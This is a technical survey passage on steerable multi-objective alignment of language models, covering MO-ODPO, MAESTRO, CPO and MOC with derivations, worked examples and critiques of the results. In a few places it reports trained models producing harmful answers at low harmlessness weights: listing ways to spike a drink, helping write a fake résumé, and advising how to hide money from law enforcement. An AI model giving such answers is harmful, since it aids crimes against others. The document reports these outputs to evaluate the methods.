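Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $p$ is the distribution the weights are drawn from, and $J_\theta(w)$ is the list of the model's average scores when the prompt requests weights $w$. A model that was the best possible at every setting of the weights would also have the highest average over $p$, because a shortfall anywhere that $p$ covers would lower that average.

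This objective rewards a model for using the weights, but sometimes only slightly. Using the invented scores for the hunting question, suppose users ask for 90/10, 50/50 and 10/90 equally often. A model that gives the best answer to each request gets an average reward of 0.80, while one that always writes the list with safety advice gets 0.70. Because a model can get most of the reward without using the weights, training can easily produce one that gives the same good compromise for every request.

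Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained an early model of this kind with a method they named Prompted-MORL, or P-MORL. Each weight was either on or off. Each prompt stated a preference for expertise (written for a schoolchild or for a PhD student), length (concise or very informative) and manner (friendly or unfriendly), which makes eight combinations. A reward model scored each answer once per preference, and PPO trained Tulu-7B, a model built on the first LLaMA, on the average of the three scores.

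Excluding ties, human raters chose the trained model in 56% of comparisons with the same model given the preferences in its prompt but no extra training. GPT-4 chose the trained model in 51%, so by GPT-4's judgments the training barely helped. The number of combinations also doubles with each new pair of preferences, and the team had to retrain P-MORL on 16 combinations when they added two more speaking styles.

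In *Steerable Alignment with Conditional Multiobjective Preference Optimization*, Manyika (2024) used DPO to train one model that users could steer along attributes such as helpfulness and humour. Manyika reported that its answers beat those of SteerLM and of separate DPO models for single attributes.

### One step of MO-ODPO

Gupta and colleagues published MO-ODPO in April 2025. It uses online DPO, where "online" means that the pairs of answers come from the model as it currently is. For each prompt, the training program does the following:

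1. It draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of weights that sum to one, and rounds them to one decimal place.
2. It puts the weights in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. The model writes two answers.
4. Reward models score both answers on every objective. They see the original prompt without the weights.
5. The program computes each answer's weighted sum and labels the answer with the higher sum as preferred.
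6. It updates the model with the DPO loss on this pair, with the weights back in the prompt.

Hiding the weights from the reward models keeps an answer's scores the same whatever the user requested. Only the weighted sum changes.

Suppose the two answers have (helpful, harmless) scores of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8). With weights of (0.8, 0.2), their weighted sums are 0.62 and 0.48, so the more helpful answer wins. With weights of (0.2, 0.8), the sums are 0.38 and 0.72, so the more harmless answer wins. The loss therefore pushes the model in opposite directions on the same two answers, depending only on the weights in the prompt.

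A pair does not teach steering if one answer scores higher on both objectives. If the scores were (0.7, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.3), for example, the first answer would win at every setting. Lee and colleagues measured how often this happens with their own reward models, using answers from a model they had trained for neither objective. On HH-RLHF, the same answer scored higher on both harmlessness and helpfulness in only 26% of pairs, so the winner depends on the weights in about three-quarters of pairs.

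Lee and colleagues point out that the loss also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. At 60/40, the answers in the example score 0.54 and 0.56, so the more harmless one wins by only 0.02, yet the pair counts as much as one with a clear winner. They add that the method needs a model whose answers already vary on both objectives, because two near-identical answers contain no information about the trade-off.

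### Results on PaLM 2

Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of PaLM 2, XS and the smaller XXS, on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries. They compared MO-ODPO with Rewards-in-Context, two ways of merging specialist models, and a version of P-MORL with numerical weights. For both model sizes and both datasets, MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than every method except merging two specialists trained with online DPO. That method scored higher on each single objective but gave worse compromises between them.

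These fronts come from the reward models used in training, so the team also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO and each baseline at 80/20 and 20/80 weights. A method won a prompt if it was better on one objective and at least tied on the other, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 points above the baselines'. Its lead was smallest over P-MORL, which suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from training with weights in the prompt, regardless of the training algorithm.

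The judge test covered only two settings, so it can't show whether the model handles 60/40 differently from 70/30. Part of MO-ODPO's lead also came from writing longer responses. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted 0.002 from the score for every token, MO-ODPO stayed ahead but the fronts moved much closer together. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

Gupta and colleagues also tried the question about getting a bank job with a fake identity. At 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness, the MO-ODPO model advised against it and listed the risks, while P-MORL explained how to write the fake résumé. But the 20% weight on harmlessness didn't prevent every harmful answer. At the same setting, when someone asked how to spike a girl's drink, the MO-ODPO model listed ways to do it and then warned that it was dangerous and possibly criminal.

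### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, different requests produce only one or two kinds of output. How often it happens depends partly on the weights that the program draws. With two objectives, a symmetric Dirichlet distribution has one setting, $\alpha$, and draws a weight $w$ for the first objective with probability density

$$p(w) \propto w^{\alpha-1}(1-w)^{\alpha-1}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ every weight is equally likely. Lower values favour the extremes and higher values favour the middle, as these probabilities show.

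| $\alpha$ | One objective gets over 90% | Both get between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Gupta and colleagues found that on HH-RLHF, low values of $\alpha$ produced a model that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, while higher values allowed it to balance them. On Reddit summaries, however, higher values produced a model that wrote much the same kind of summary whatever the request. The best values of $\alpha$ were 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.7 for the summaries.

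A model trained mostly on extreme requests needs only two kinds of answer, and a model trained mostly on balanced requests needs only one, so both failures make sense. It's less obvious why one dataset is prone to the first failure and the other to the second.

The best $\alpha$ may depend on how strongly the objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 5 on HH-RLHF. A value of 5 worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, where it flattened the front and 0.5 restored it. The scorers for humour and helpfulness agree more often, on 38% of pairs. When objectives conflict sharply, small changes in the weights probably reverse enough labels to keep the model's answers distinct. When they conflict less, training may need to include extreme requests for the model to learn to vary its answers much. Two pairs of objectives are too few to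 settle this.

Gupta and colleagues say that a suitable choice of $\alpha$ easily avoids collapse. But each candidate value needs its own training run, and they tried five. *Conditional Language Policy* (2024), which also gives objectives their own parameters, reported the same sensitivity to this choice in models that rely on the prompt alone.

Lee and colleagues had less success with the method. They rebuilt MO-ODPO for Llama 2 7B and searched over the learning rate, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but still got a collapsed front after four passes through the data. They suspect their starting model was harder to steer. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, whereas the original work trained the whole model. No code was available, so they may also have made a mistake in the rebuild.

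Newer models have the same problem. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) tested a prompt-conditioned baseline on three Qwen models and Olmo 3 7B, all from 2025 or 2026. They trained it with GRPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, and separately on solving maths problems while obeying instructions about format, length or wording. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest average score across all settings for Qwen3.5-9B.

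| Score | One model, weights in the prompt | Five GRPO specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Harmlessness | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Correct maths answers | 2.7 points | 29.3 points |
| Instructions followed | 2.0 points | 19.8 points |

On the maths task, the specialists covered about ten times the range of the prompt-conditioned model. The prompt-conditioned model's scores also often moved the wrong way. Over the ten steps between its 11 settings, helpfulness on Qwen3.5-9B fell on three steps that should have raised it. On Olmo 3 7B, helpfulness and harmlessness each moved the wrong way on five of the ten steps, which is no better than chance.

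This was a baseline in a paper about another method, so it may not have been tuned as carefully as possible. Its prompt also named the objectives with labels such as "pku_helpfulness" without explaining them. Still, the paper's main method gives each objective separate parameters, and its scores varied much more after training on the same number of answers.

### MAESTRO's moving distribution

An average has a weakness even when the model doesn't collapse. Suppose that 90% of the drawn weights are easy to serve and 10% are hard. One model earns 0.7 on the easy weights and 0.5 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.68. Another earns 0.8 and 0.4, for an average of 0.76. Training on the average favours the second model, although users with hard preferences are worse off. Lee and colleagues prove the general version of this point and propose to maximise the worst case instead:

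$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\, w \cdot J_\theta(w) \,\big]$$

This is the objective of MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026. Here $\alpha$ has one entry per objective, so the distribution can lean towards one of them. Training adjusts the model to raise the return and adjusts $\alpha$ to lower it, which moves the drawn weights towards those where the model currently does worst. Their "adversary" is just the rule for updating $\alpha$.

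The earlier paper *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maximises the lowest score among the objectives, which produces one fixed compromise. MAESTRO instead looks for the preferences it serves worst, while still aiming to serve all the others.

Training starts with every entry of $\alpha$ at 1, so that all weights are equally likely. It then repeats four steps:

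1. Draw eight prompts and eight sets of weights, and let the model answer.
2. Score the answers and convert the scores to approximate ranks within the batch.
3. Update $\alpha$ so that weights with poor results become more likely.
4. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and train the model on its answers with PPO.

**The rank-based score.** For answer $j$ and objective $m$, with $B = 8$ answers in the batch,

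$$\tilde r_j^{(m)} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \sigma\big(\tau\,(r_j^{(m)} - r_k^{(m)})\big), \qquad R_j = \sum_m w_j^{(m)}\, \tilde r_j^{(m)}$$

Each comparison with another answer contributes a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie. The result is roughly the share of the other answers that this one beats. A larger $\tau$ (the default is 1) brings the result closer to a true rank. Without this conversion, an objective with numerically larger scores would dominate the update to $\alpha$.

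**The multiplicative update.** Each entry of $\alpha$ then changes by a factor:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)\big(\log w_j^{(i)} - \mathbb{E}[\log w^{(i)}]\big)$$

where $\bar R$ is the batch average and $\eta$ is 0.1 for two objectives. If answers do worse than average when the weight on objective $i$ is unusually high, $g_i$ is negative and $\alpha_i$ grows. If balanced requests get the worst results, both entries grow and the distribution narrows around the middle. Multiplying by a positive factor keeps every entry above zero, as a Dirichlet distribution requires, and the program also holds the entries between 0.001 and 100.

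In a batch of two answers, one might have weights (0.8, 0.2) and $R = 0.4$, and the other weights (0.2, 0.8) and $R = 0.6$. The model does worse when the first objective has more weight. Starting from (1, 1), the update gives $g = (-0.069, 0.069)$ and moves $\alpha$ to about (1.007, 0.993), which raises the average weight on the first objective from 50% to 50.3%. With steps this small, the distribution moves far only if many batches push it the same way.

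Lee and colleagues use a distribution over weights because the single worst set of weights could change abruptly from step to step, and the model would be rewarded only for improving at that one point. Using a Dirichlet distribution loses some flexibility. With two objectives, for example, it can't concentrate on both 30/70 and 70/30 while avoiding 50/50.

To update the policy, PPO estimates how much better each answer did than expected on each objective, then adds these estimates up using the requested weights. It uses the raw scores, whereas the update to $\alpha$ uses ranks, so the two updates don't optimise quite the same quantity. Lee and colleagues describe the update to $\alpha$ as a heuristic motivated by the max-min formula.

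### What MAESTRO achieved

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and compared MAESTRO with five other methods, including Bone Soups, which merges models each trained on a mixture of rewards. The table shows harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Lowest return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
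| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 |

MAESTRO's lead is most convincing on the lowest return, since every method faces the same hard preferences. For humour and helpfulness, its lowest return was 1.08, and the next best was 0.67. Its plotted fronts matched or beat those of specialists trained separately for each setting. It also still led the other methods after rescoring with reward models that none of them had trained on.

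On Reddit summaries, where the two scorers barely conflict, MAESTRO and Bone Soups scored almost the same on hypervolume, at 1.48 and 1.47, and Bone Soups had the higher minimum return. When Lee and colleagues used a different summary scorer, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every setting. But even the specialists barely differed from one another, so there was hardly any trade-off to learn.

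The researchers ran several ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time, which help explain where the gains come from. The most important one replaced the moving distribution with fixed ones, which makes MAESTRO close to P-MORL with numerical weights. For harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF, MAESTRO covered the same range as the best fixed setting and scored somewhat higher along it. Its advantage was much larger for humour and helpfulness. No fixed setting did well on both pairs of objectives.

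The rank-based score made little difference. Rescaling the rewards to a common range gave similar fronts, and so did values of $\tau$ from 0.5 to 5. The main benefit of the rank-based score is that it doesn't require knowing the range of each reward in advance.

The descriptions in the prompt mattered more. Without MAESTRO's explanations of the objectives, the fronts lost coverage at the extremes, especially for humour and helpfulness. The explanations are specific. For humour, the instruction is to "keep it brief and casual" and perhaps ask a clarifying question, which the humour scorer happens to reward. The explanations give the model a varied set of answers to start from, which reinforcement learning needs.

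This makes the comparison with MO-ODPO less fair than it looks. The rebuilt MO-ODPO kept its original prompt, which only names the objectives. The baseline of Karouzos and Aletras also used a prompt that only names them, and both methods steered poorly. Adding descriptions to those prompts would be an easy experiment.

A shared model may also need a weaker KL penalty than a model trained for a single objective. With two objectives, each gets an average weight of about a half, so its influence on behaviour that doesn't change with the request is half as strong as it would be alone, while the penalty stays at full strength. Lee and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 on HH-RLHF and saw better fronts, although they also relaxed a separate limit on drift in those runs.

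### Badly served or merely hard?

The guarantees for both objectives assume that one model can come close to the best possible return at every setting of the weights. Lee and colleagues prove that a model within $\varepsilon$ of the best return at every setting is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best max-min result. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, that model would also be optimal under any fixed distribution, and the adversary would provide no benefit except perhaps faster training. MAESTRO is useful because real models don't achieve the best return at every setting.

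It is unclear how far a single model trained this way falls short of specialist models. Gupta and colleagues found MO-ODPO comparable to five specialists trained with online DPO, which together used 2.5 times as much compute. Lee and colleagues also found that their fronts matched those of the specialists. However, a matching front doesn't show that the model produces the trade-off each prompt requests.

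Comparing returns at the requested weights avoids this problem. On a rescaled version of the inner product, the prompt-conditioned Qwen3.5-9B of Karouzos and Aletras scored 0.88 for helpfulness and harmlessness, slightly above the GRPO specialists at 0.86. It gave good answers but hardly responded to the weights. On the maths task it scored 0.73 and the specialists 0.80. The specialists' average covers five settings instead of 11, with a larger share of extremes, which probably raises their score a little. Even so, the assumption looks doubtful on a task where different weights call for very different answers.

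When the assumption fails, the max-min objective can also focus training on preferences the model already serves as well as possible. A low return can mean that the model serves a preference badly, or only that the preference is hard to serve. In the hunting example, the best possible return is 0.83 at 90/10 and 0.70 at 50/50. A model that earns 0.75 at 90/10 and 0.70 at 50/50 can improve only at 90/10, but the adversary would still draw weights closer to 50/50 because the return there is lower.

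Ranks don't solve this. Imagine a perfectly steerable model whose answer beats a share $w$ of the others on the first objective and a share $1-w$ on the second when the weights are $(w, 1-w)$. Its rank-based score is

$$R = w^2 + (1-w)^2$$

which is 1 at either extreme and 0.5 in the middle. The adversary would therefore push towards balanced weights even though the model is doing exactly what users ask. Lee and colleagues report that returns were much lower near the centre than at the extremes and that the adversary concentrated there, on what they call genuinely conflicting trade-offs. We would see the same pattern whether or not the model served those preferences badly.

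The max-min objective, taken literally, does not require steering. A model that always writes the list with safety advice earns 0.70 at every setting. A model that answers every request perfectly also has a lowest return of 0.70, at the 50/50 setting, so the two tie. The incentive to steer comes from the spread of the drawn weights, and it shrinks as their distribution narrows.

MAESTRO's strong results on humour and helpfulness are then a little puzzling, because a fixed distribution concentrated in the middle did worst there. The reason may be that the updates are slow. Training begins with all weights equally likely, and the model may learn to use them before the distribution has narrowed much. If so, a fixed schedule that moves from uniformly sampled weights to balanced ones might work as well as the adversary, and would be the obvious control. Karouzos and Aletras use the opposite schedule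 for their own method, starting at 50/50 and widening towards the extremes.

A better target for the adversary would be the shortfall from the best possible return at each setting. Measuring this exactly takes a specialist for every setting, but three more training runs, for specialists at 0/100, 50/50 and 100/0, would give a rough ceiling on the best possible return at every setting in between. This works because the best possible return, plotted against the weight, never rises above a straight line between two of its points.

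## How can the loss hold the model to the requested ratio?

MO-ODPO and MAESTRO train a model to maximise the weighted sum of its scores. Neither loss has a term that penalises a mismatch between those scores and the requested numbers, so a user who reads "60% helpful, 40% harmless" as a ratio or as target levels may get something quite different, even from a perfectly trained model. Controllable Preference Optimization (CPO, 2024) and Multi-Objective Control (MOC, 2026) add a matching term, which penalises the distance between the achieved and requested scores.

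### Why scores don't follow the weights

The simulated fisherman of He and colleagues illustrates the problem. The agent collects about 100 items per episode, in any mixture of wood and fish. Suppose the weights are 60% on wood and 40% on fish. A catch of 60 wood and 40 fish has a weighted sum of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, but 100 pieces of wood have a weighted sum of 60, so the agent that maximizes the sum collects only wood. At 50/50, every mixture has a weighted sum of 50, so none is better than another. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) works through the same case, in which every point on a straight front is optimal under equal weights.

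With a KL penalty, the outcome shifts gradually, but the size of the shift depends on $\beta$, which sets how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. Suppose a model has two answers to a question, one scoring (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and starts out equally likely to give either. The formula for the ideal result of KL-penalised training then gives these average scores, as percentages.

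| $\beta$ | Scores at 60/40 | Scores at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88 / 12 | 99.8 / 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 73 / 27 | 95 / 5 |
| 0.5 | 60 / 40 | 77 / 23 |
| 1 | 55 / 45 | 65 / 35 |

The averages come close to the request only when $\beta$ is around 0.5, and that value is specific to this example. Developers normally choose $\beta$ to keep the text sensible, but their choice also changes the result of a 60/40 request.

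Equal steps in the weights don't produce equal steps in the scores either. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derived how fast the outcome moves along the front as the weight $w$ changes. For a model that makes a single choice, the speed is

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + w^2}\;\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2)$$

where the variance is over the model's answers at that weight. The outcome moves quickly while the answers still differ in which objective they favour, and slowly once nearly all of them favour the same one. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on Reddit summaries at evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes was about 5.9 times the smallest.

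### Controllable Preference Optimization

Guo and colleagues built CPO, which uses tags such as "Helpfulness: 5", on Mistral-7B. Helpfulness and honesty have five levels, while harmlessness has two, harmful and harmless.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on answers with their ratings in the prompt, much as in SteerLM. The team used 114,000 examples, including 60,000 ordinary conversations. Equal numbers of the rated examples specified one, two or three objectives, so that the model would learn to handle incomplete requests.

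The second stage is DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers. Each prompt in the data came with four answers from different models, and the preferred answer in a pair is the one with the higher value of

$$R = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the user fixed objective } i \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the answer's rating, $c_i$ is the requested level, $\omega_i$ is the importance of the objective, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly the rating is matched to the requested level. The team gave all objectives equal importance and set $\lambda_i$ to 0.5.

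Suppose a user asks for a helpfulness of 3 and leaves honesty open. The first answer is rated 5 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty, and the second is rated 3 and 3.5. Without the common factor $\omega_i$, the first answer scores −0.5 × 2 + 4 = 3 and the second scores 0 + 3.5 = 3.5. The second answer scores higher even though it is worse on both objectives. Without the request, the first would score higher, with 9 against 6.5.

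The matching term made the model respond to the requested level. The table shows average scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Requested helpfulness | First stage only | Followed by ordinary DPO | Followed by CPO's second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 |

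Ordinary DPO nearly erased the control learned in the first stage, leaving a range of 0.37 points. CPO widened the range to 5.63, almost entirely by making the answers at low levels worse. At level 5 it gained only 0.09 over ordinary DPO. Its scores also rose unevenly, by 3.2 points between levels 2 and 3 and almost nothing between 4 and 5. On a hallucination test, honesty rose from 5.36 at level 1 to 8.80 at level 5, but fell between levels 2 and 3.

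The contrast is clearest for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving, the model trained with CPO scored 1.56 when asked to be harmful and 7.64 when asked to be harmless. After ordinary DPO, the scores were 7.50 and 7.20, so the request made no useful difference.

Guo and colleagues also report that CPO reduces the conflict between the three objectives, with an average score of 7.69 against 6.38 for DPO. But the 7.69 combines three runs. The scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each come from the run that requested a 5 for that objective. Separately, those runs averaged 6.26, 6.71 and 5.92 across the three objectives. In the run that requested a harmlessness of 5, the helpfulness score fell to 4.09. The combined figure is fair for a system that has information about the kind of prompt in advance, but the DPO model did not have this information.

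The benchmark tables contain no run that requests 5 on all three objectives, but one published example suggests that such requests can work. The model was asked how to hide money from law enforcement. It recommended offshore accounts and shell companies when the prompt requested 5 for helpfulness and honesty. When the prompt also requested 5 for harmlessness, it warned that this was illegal and offered lawful ways to protect wealth.

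As the team raised $\lambda$, which sets how strongly the loss enforces the requested ratio, control kept improving, but answer quality first rose and then fell. They found 0.4 satisfactory and concluded that too much control can damage the model's ability to write.

### MOC: from a constraint to a loss

MOC applies matching to preference weights and trains with PPO. Its forerunner, from *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), trained agents on tasks with up to six objectives. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this earlier approach has to solve a constrained optimisation problem over the gradients at every update. That takes a lot of computation for a language model with billions of parameters, and much of MOC's derivation is about avoiding it.

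He and colleagues start with a constrained problem. Let $J_i$ be the usual RLHF objective for reward $i$ and $\bar r_i$ the model's average score on that reward when the prompt requests weights $w$. They want to maximise every $J_i$ while keeping the scores close to the weights:

$$\max_\theta\; (J_1, \dots, J_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\bar r_i - w_i)^2 \le \phi \;\text{ for every } w$$

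The left side of the constraint is the mean squared error (MSE) between the scores and the weights, and $\phi$ is the tolerance. Training used $\phi = 0.1$ and 11 settings, from 0/100 to 100/0.

Enforcing a separate constraint for each setting would be hard, so they replace the constraints with a hinge penalty, which is zero while the error is within the tolerance and grows with any excess. They also merge the $N$ rewards into a weighted sum. Two terms remain to be maximised:

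$$w \cdot J \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\max(0,\; \mathrm{MSE} - \phi)$$

The first term of the loss favors high rewards, and the second favors a match to the requested ratio. The new problem is looser than the original, as He and colleagues point out, because a model can now break the constraint by incurring a penalty.

**Choosing the coefficients.** Training needs a single objective, so the two terms get coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ that sum to one. MOC recalculates these during training. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two terms, meaning the directions in which to change the parameters to increase each term fastest. The min-norm rule picks the mixture with the shortest length:

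$$\min_{c_1 + c_2 = 1,\; c_i \ge 0}\; \lVert c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2 \rVert^2$$

A small step along the shortest mixture improves both terms unless the mixture's length is zero, in which case no small step can improve both.

While the penalty is active, the two gradients are

$$g_1 = \sum_i w_i \nabla J_i, \qquad g_2 = \sum_i (w_i - \bar r_i)\, \nabla J_i$$

The second formula replaces the gradient of the average score with the gradient of the RLHF objective, and omits a constant factor that equals 1 when there are two objectives.

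Suppose the request is 60/40 and both scores are currently 1. For simplicity, assume the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness are perpendicular and have length one, so we can write each direction as a pair of numbers.

1. The first term gives $g_1 = (0.6, 0.4)$, which raises both scores.
2. The error is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, which exceeds 0.1, so the penalty is active.
3. The second term gives $g_2 = (0.6 - 1,\; 0.4 - 1) = (-0.4, -0.6)$, which lowers both scores.
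4. The shortest mixture has $c_1 = c_2 = 0.5$ and is (0.1, −0.1).

The step raises helpfulness, lowers harmlessness, and improves both terms by the same small amount. Following $g_1$ alone would have made the match worse.

**Avoiding the extra backward passes.** A backward pass calculates how each parameter affects a result, and it is one of the expensive parts of training. The exact rule needs $N + 1$ of them, or three for two objectives. He and colleagues instead bound the squared length of the mixture by a product:

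$$\Big\lVert \sum_i \big(c_1 w_i - c_2 (r_i - w_i)\big) A_i \Big\rVert^2 \times \lVert \nabla_\theta \pi \rVert^2$$

$A_i$ is the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better the answer did than expected on objective $i$. It is set to zero wherever PPO would block the update for being too large. The part with $c_2$ drops out while the penalty is inactive. The coefficients appear only in the first factor, so the program minimises only that factor. A short formula gives the best coefficients from the weights, scores and advantages, which the program already has. It then needs a backward pass only for the combined objective.

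The shortcut may not preserve the guarantee that both terms improve, because that guarantee applies to coefficients calculated from the true gradients, and minimising a bound need not find them. The proof also has a gap, because its last step drops a factor of $1/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a probability. That factor is at least 1, so dropping it can make the expression smaller than the quantity it is supposed to bound. For one answer treated as a whole, the factor multiplies both terms equally and wouldn't change the coefficients, so the gap may matter little in practice.

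### Results on fish, wood and Llama 2

On the fish-and-wood task, He and colleagues trained one MOC agent to handle nine requested ratios, from 10/90 to 90/10, and compared it with a separate PPO agent for each ratio. The amounts of fish and wood the MOC agent collected were on the Pareto front and close to the requested proportions, while the PPO agents collected lopsided amounts.

This shows that matching can enforce a ratio, but it doesn't show that PPO failed. With a straight front, collecting only wood is optimal for any weight above 50% on wood. Weighted sums also don't always give lopsided catches. In Jiang and colleagues' version of the task, evenly spaced weights gave fairly evenly spaced catches, with the largest gap 1.75 times the smallest. This is probably because their theory assumes a penalty for drifting from a reference policy.

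For language, the team trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF prompts, using a small set of added parameters and one A6000 graphics card. The table shows the hypervolume for each pair of objectives.

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Specialists (MORLHF) | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.10 | 8.91 |

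MOC's result for humour and helpfulness is suspiciously good. It doubled the specialists' hypervolume, even though a specialist has an easier task than a shared model with an added constraint. The specialists covered fewer settings, but that can't be the main reason, because the merged models of Rewarded soups covered all 11 and scored even lower. More likely, the PPO runs behind both baselines learned less than they could have. MOC's lead of about 10% over Rewards-in-Context on harmlessness and helpfulness is easier to believe.

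A later comparison with MODPO, the method from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, is less informative because a single setting could hardly have competed with 11. Training MODPO is resource-intensive, so He and colleagues trained it only at 50/50, and its hypervolume was 3.75.

The published answers are a useful check on the scores. One question was how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping. At 100% helpfulness, the answer was to approach slowly or distract it with food. At 100% humour, the answer was to use a really big hat. At 50/50, the answer was to use enchantments and leather armour, as if the question were about a video game. That answer is something of a compromise, but it's hard to find anything helpful in it.

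The best evidence for the matching term itself comes from an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, in which the team removed one term at a time.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 10.91 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 0.56 |
| Matching only | 1.87 | 0.02 |

Without matching, the order of the outcomes became much less reliable. The weighted-sum version is close to P-MORL with numerical weights. Its prompt contains only tags and numbers, without the descriptions that helped MAESTRO, so matching may partly compensate for an uninformative prompt.

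The last row is more surprising because the matching term, which is supposed to provide the control, produced none on its own. The likely reason is the scale of the scores.

### What scale does matching assume?

Reward-model scores have to be rescaled before anyone can compare them with weights. He and colleagues use

$$\frac{r - r_{\text{mean}}}{2\, r_{\text{std}}} + 1$$

where the mean and standard deviation are running figures that the program updates during training. They say this puts the rewards in a similar range to the weights. But an average answer then scores 1 on every objective, and a request for less than 1 is a request for a below-average answer. Turning the formula round gives the targets in standard deviations from the average answer.

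| Request | Target on first objective | Target on second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | average | 2.0 below |
| 80/20 | 0.4 below | 1.6 below |
| 60/40 | 0.8 below | 1.2 below |
| 50/50 | 1.0 below | 1.0 below |

No request sets an above-average target for any objective. The matching term therefore pushes a typical answer's scores down, which would explain the very low hypervolume when the team trained on matching alone.

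The running mean also changes what a target stands for during training. If the answers improve, the mean rises, and an answer that earned 1 early on earns less later, so a target of 0.6 no longer represents the same quality. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines several rewards to train medical chat models, avoids this shift by estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning begins. Doing the same in MOC would keep the meaning of its targets fixed, though they would remain below average.

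Subtracting a single mean for all prompts does not make rewards comparable across prompts. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a reward model's arbitrary zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. Two reward models could rank the answers to each prompt identically, yet one might give every answer about yogurt a high score and every answer about hunting a low one, while the other does the reverse. A target of 0.6 could then be easy to exceed on one prompt and impossible to reach on another. Subtracting the average reward over several answers to the same prompt would remove this offset, but it would require generating more answers.

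Even with perfect scores, MOC's penalty would not enforce a ratio. For a 60/40 request, it penalizes scores of (1.2, 0.8), which have exactly the right proportions, because their error is 0.26. It accepts scores of (0.4, 0.6), which reverse the proportions, because their error of 0.04 is well within the tolerance. He et al. describe their measure as an approximation to one that compares only directions, which would have given the right result in both cases. The tolerance is also wide compared with the spacing of the requests. A model that scored (0.5, 0.5) at every setting would satisfy the constraint at seven of the 11 settings, from 20/80 to 80/20.

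### Can matching lower a score that could be higher?

It can, and in the worked example it did. Because the coefficients sum to one, the combined update gives objective $i$ an effective weight of

$$c_1 w_i - c_2(\bar r_i - w_i) = w_i - c_2\, \bar r_i$$

The effective weight is negative whenever the score exceeds $w_i / c_2$. In the example, harmlessness had a weight of 0.4 and a score of 1, so with $c_2 = 0.5$ its effective weight was −0.1. The model would learn to give less harmless answers because harmlessness was ahead of its target. If both scores were 1.5, one standard deviation above average, the min-norm rule would change the coefficients, but the step would still be (0.1, −0.1).

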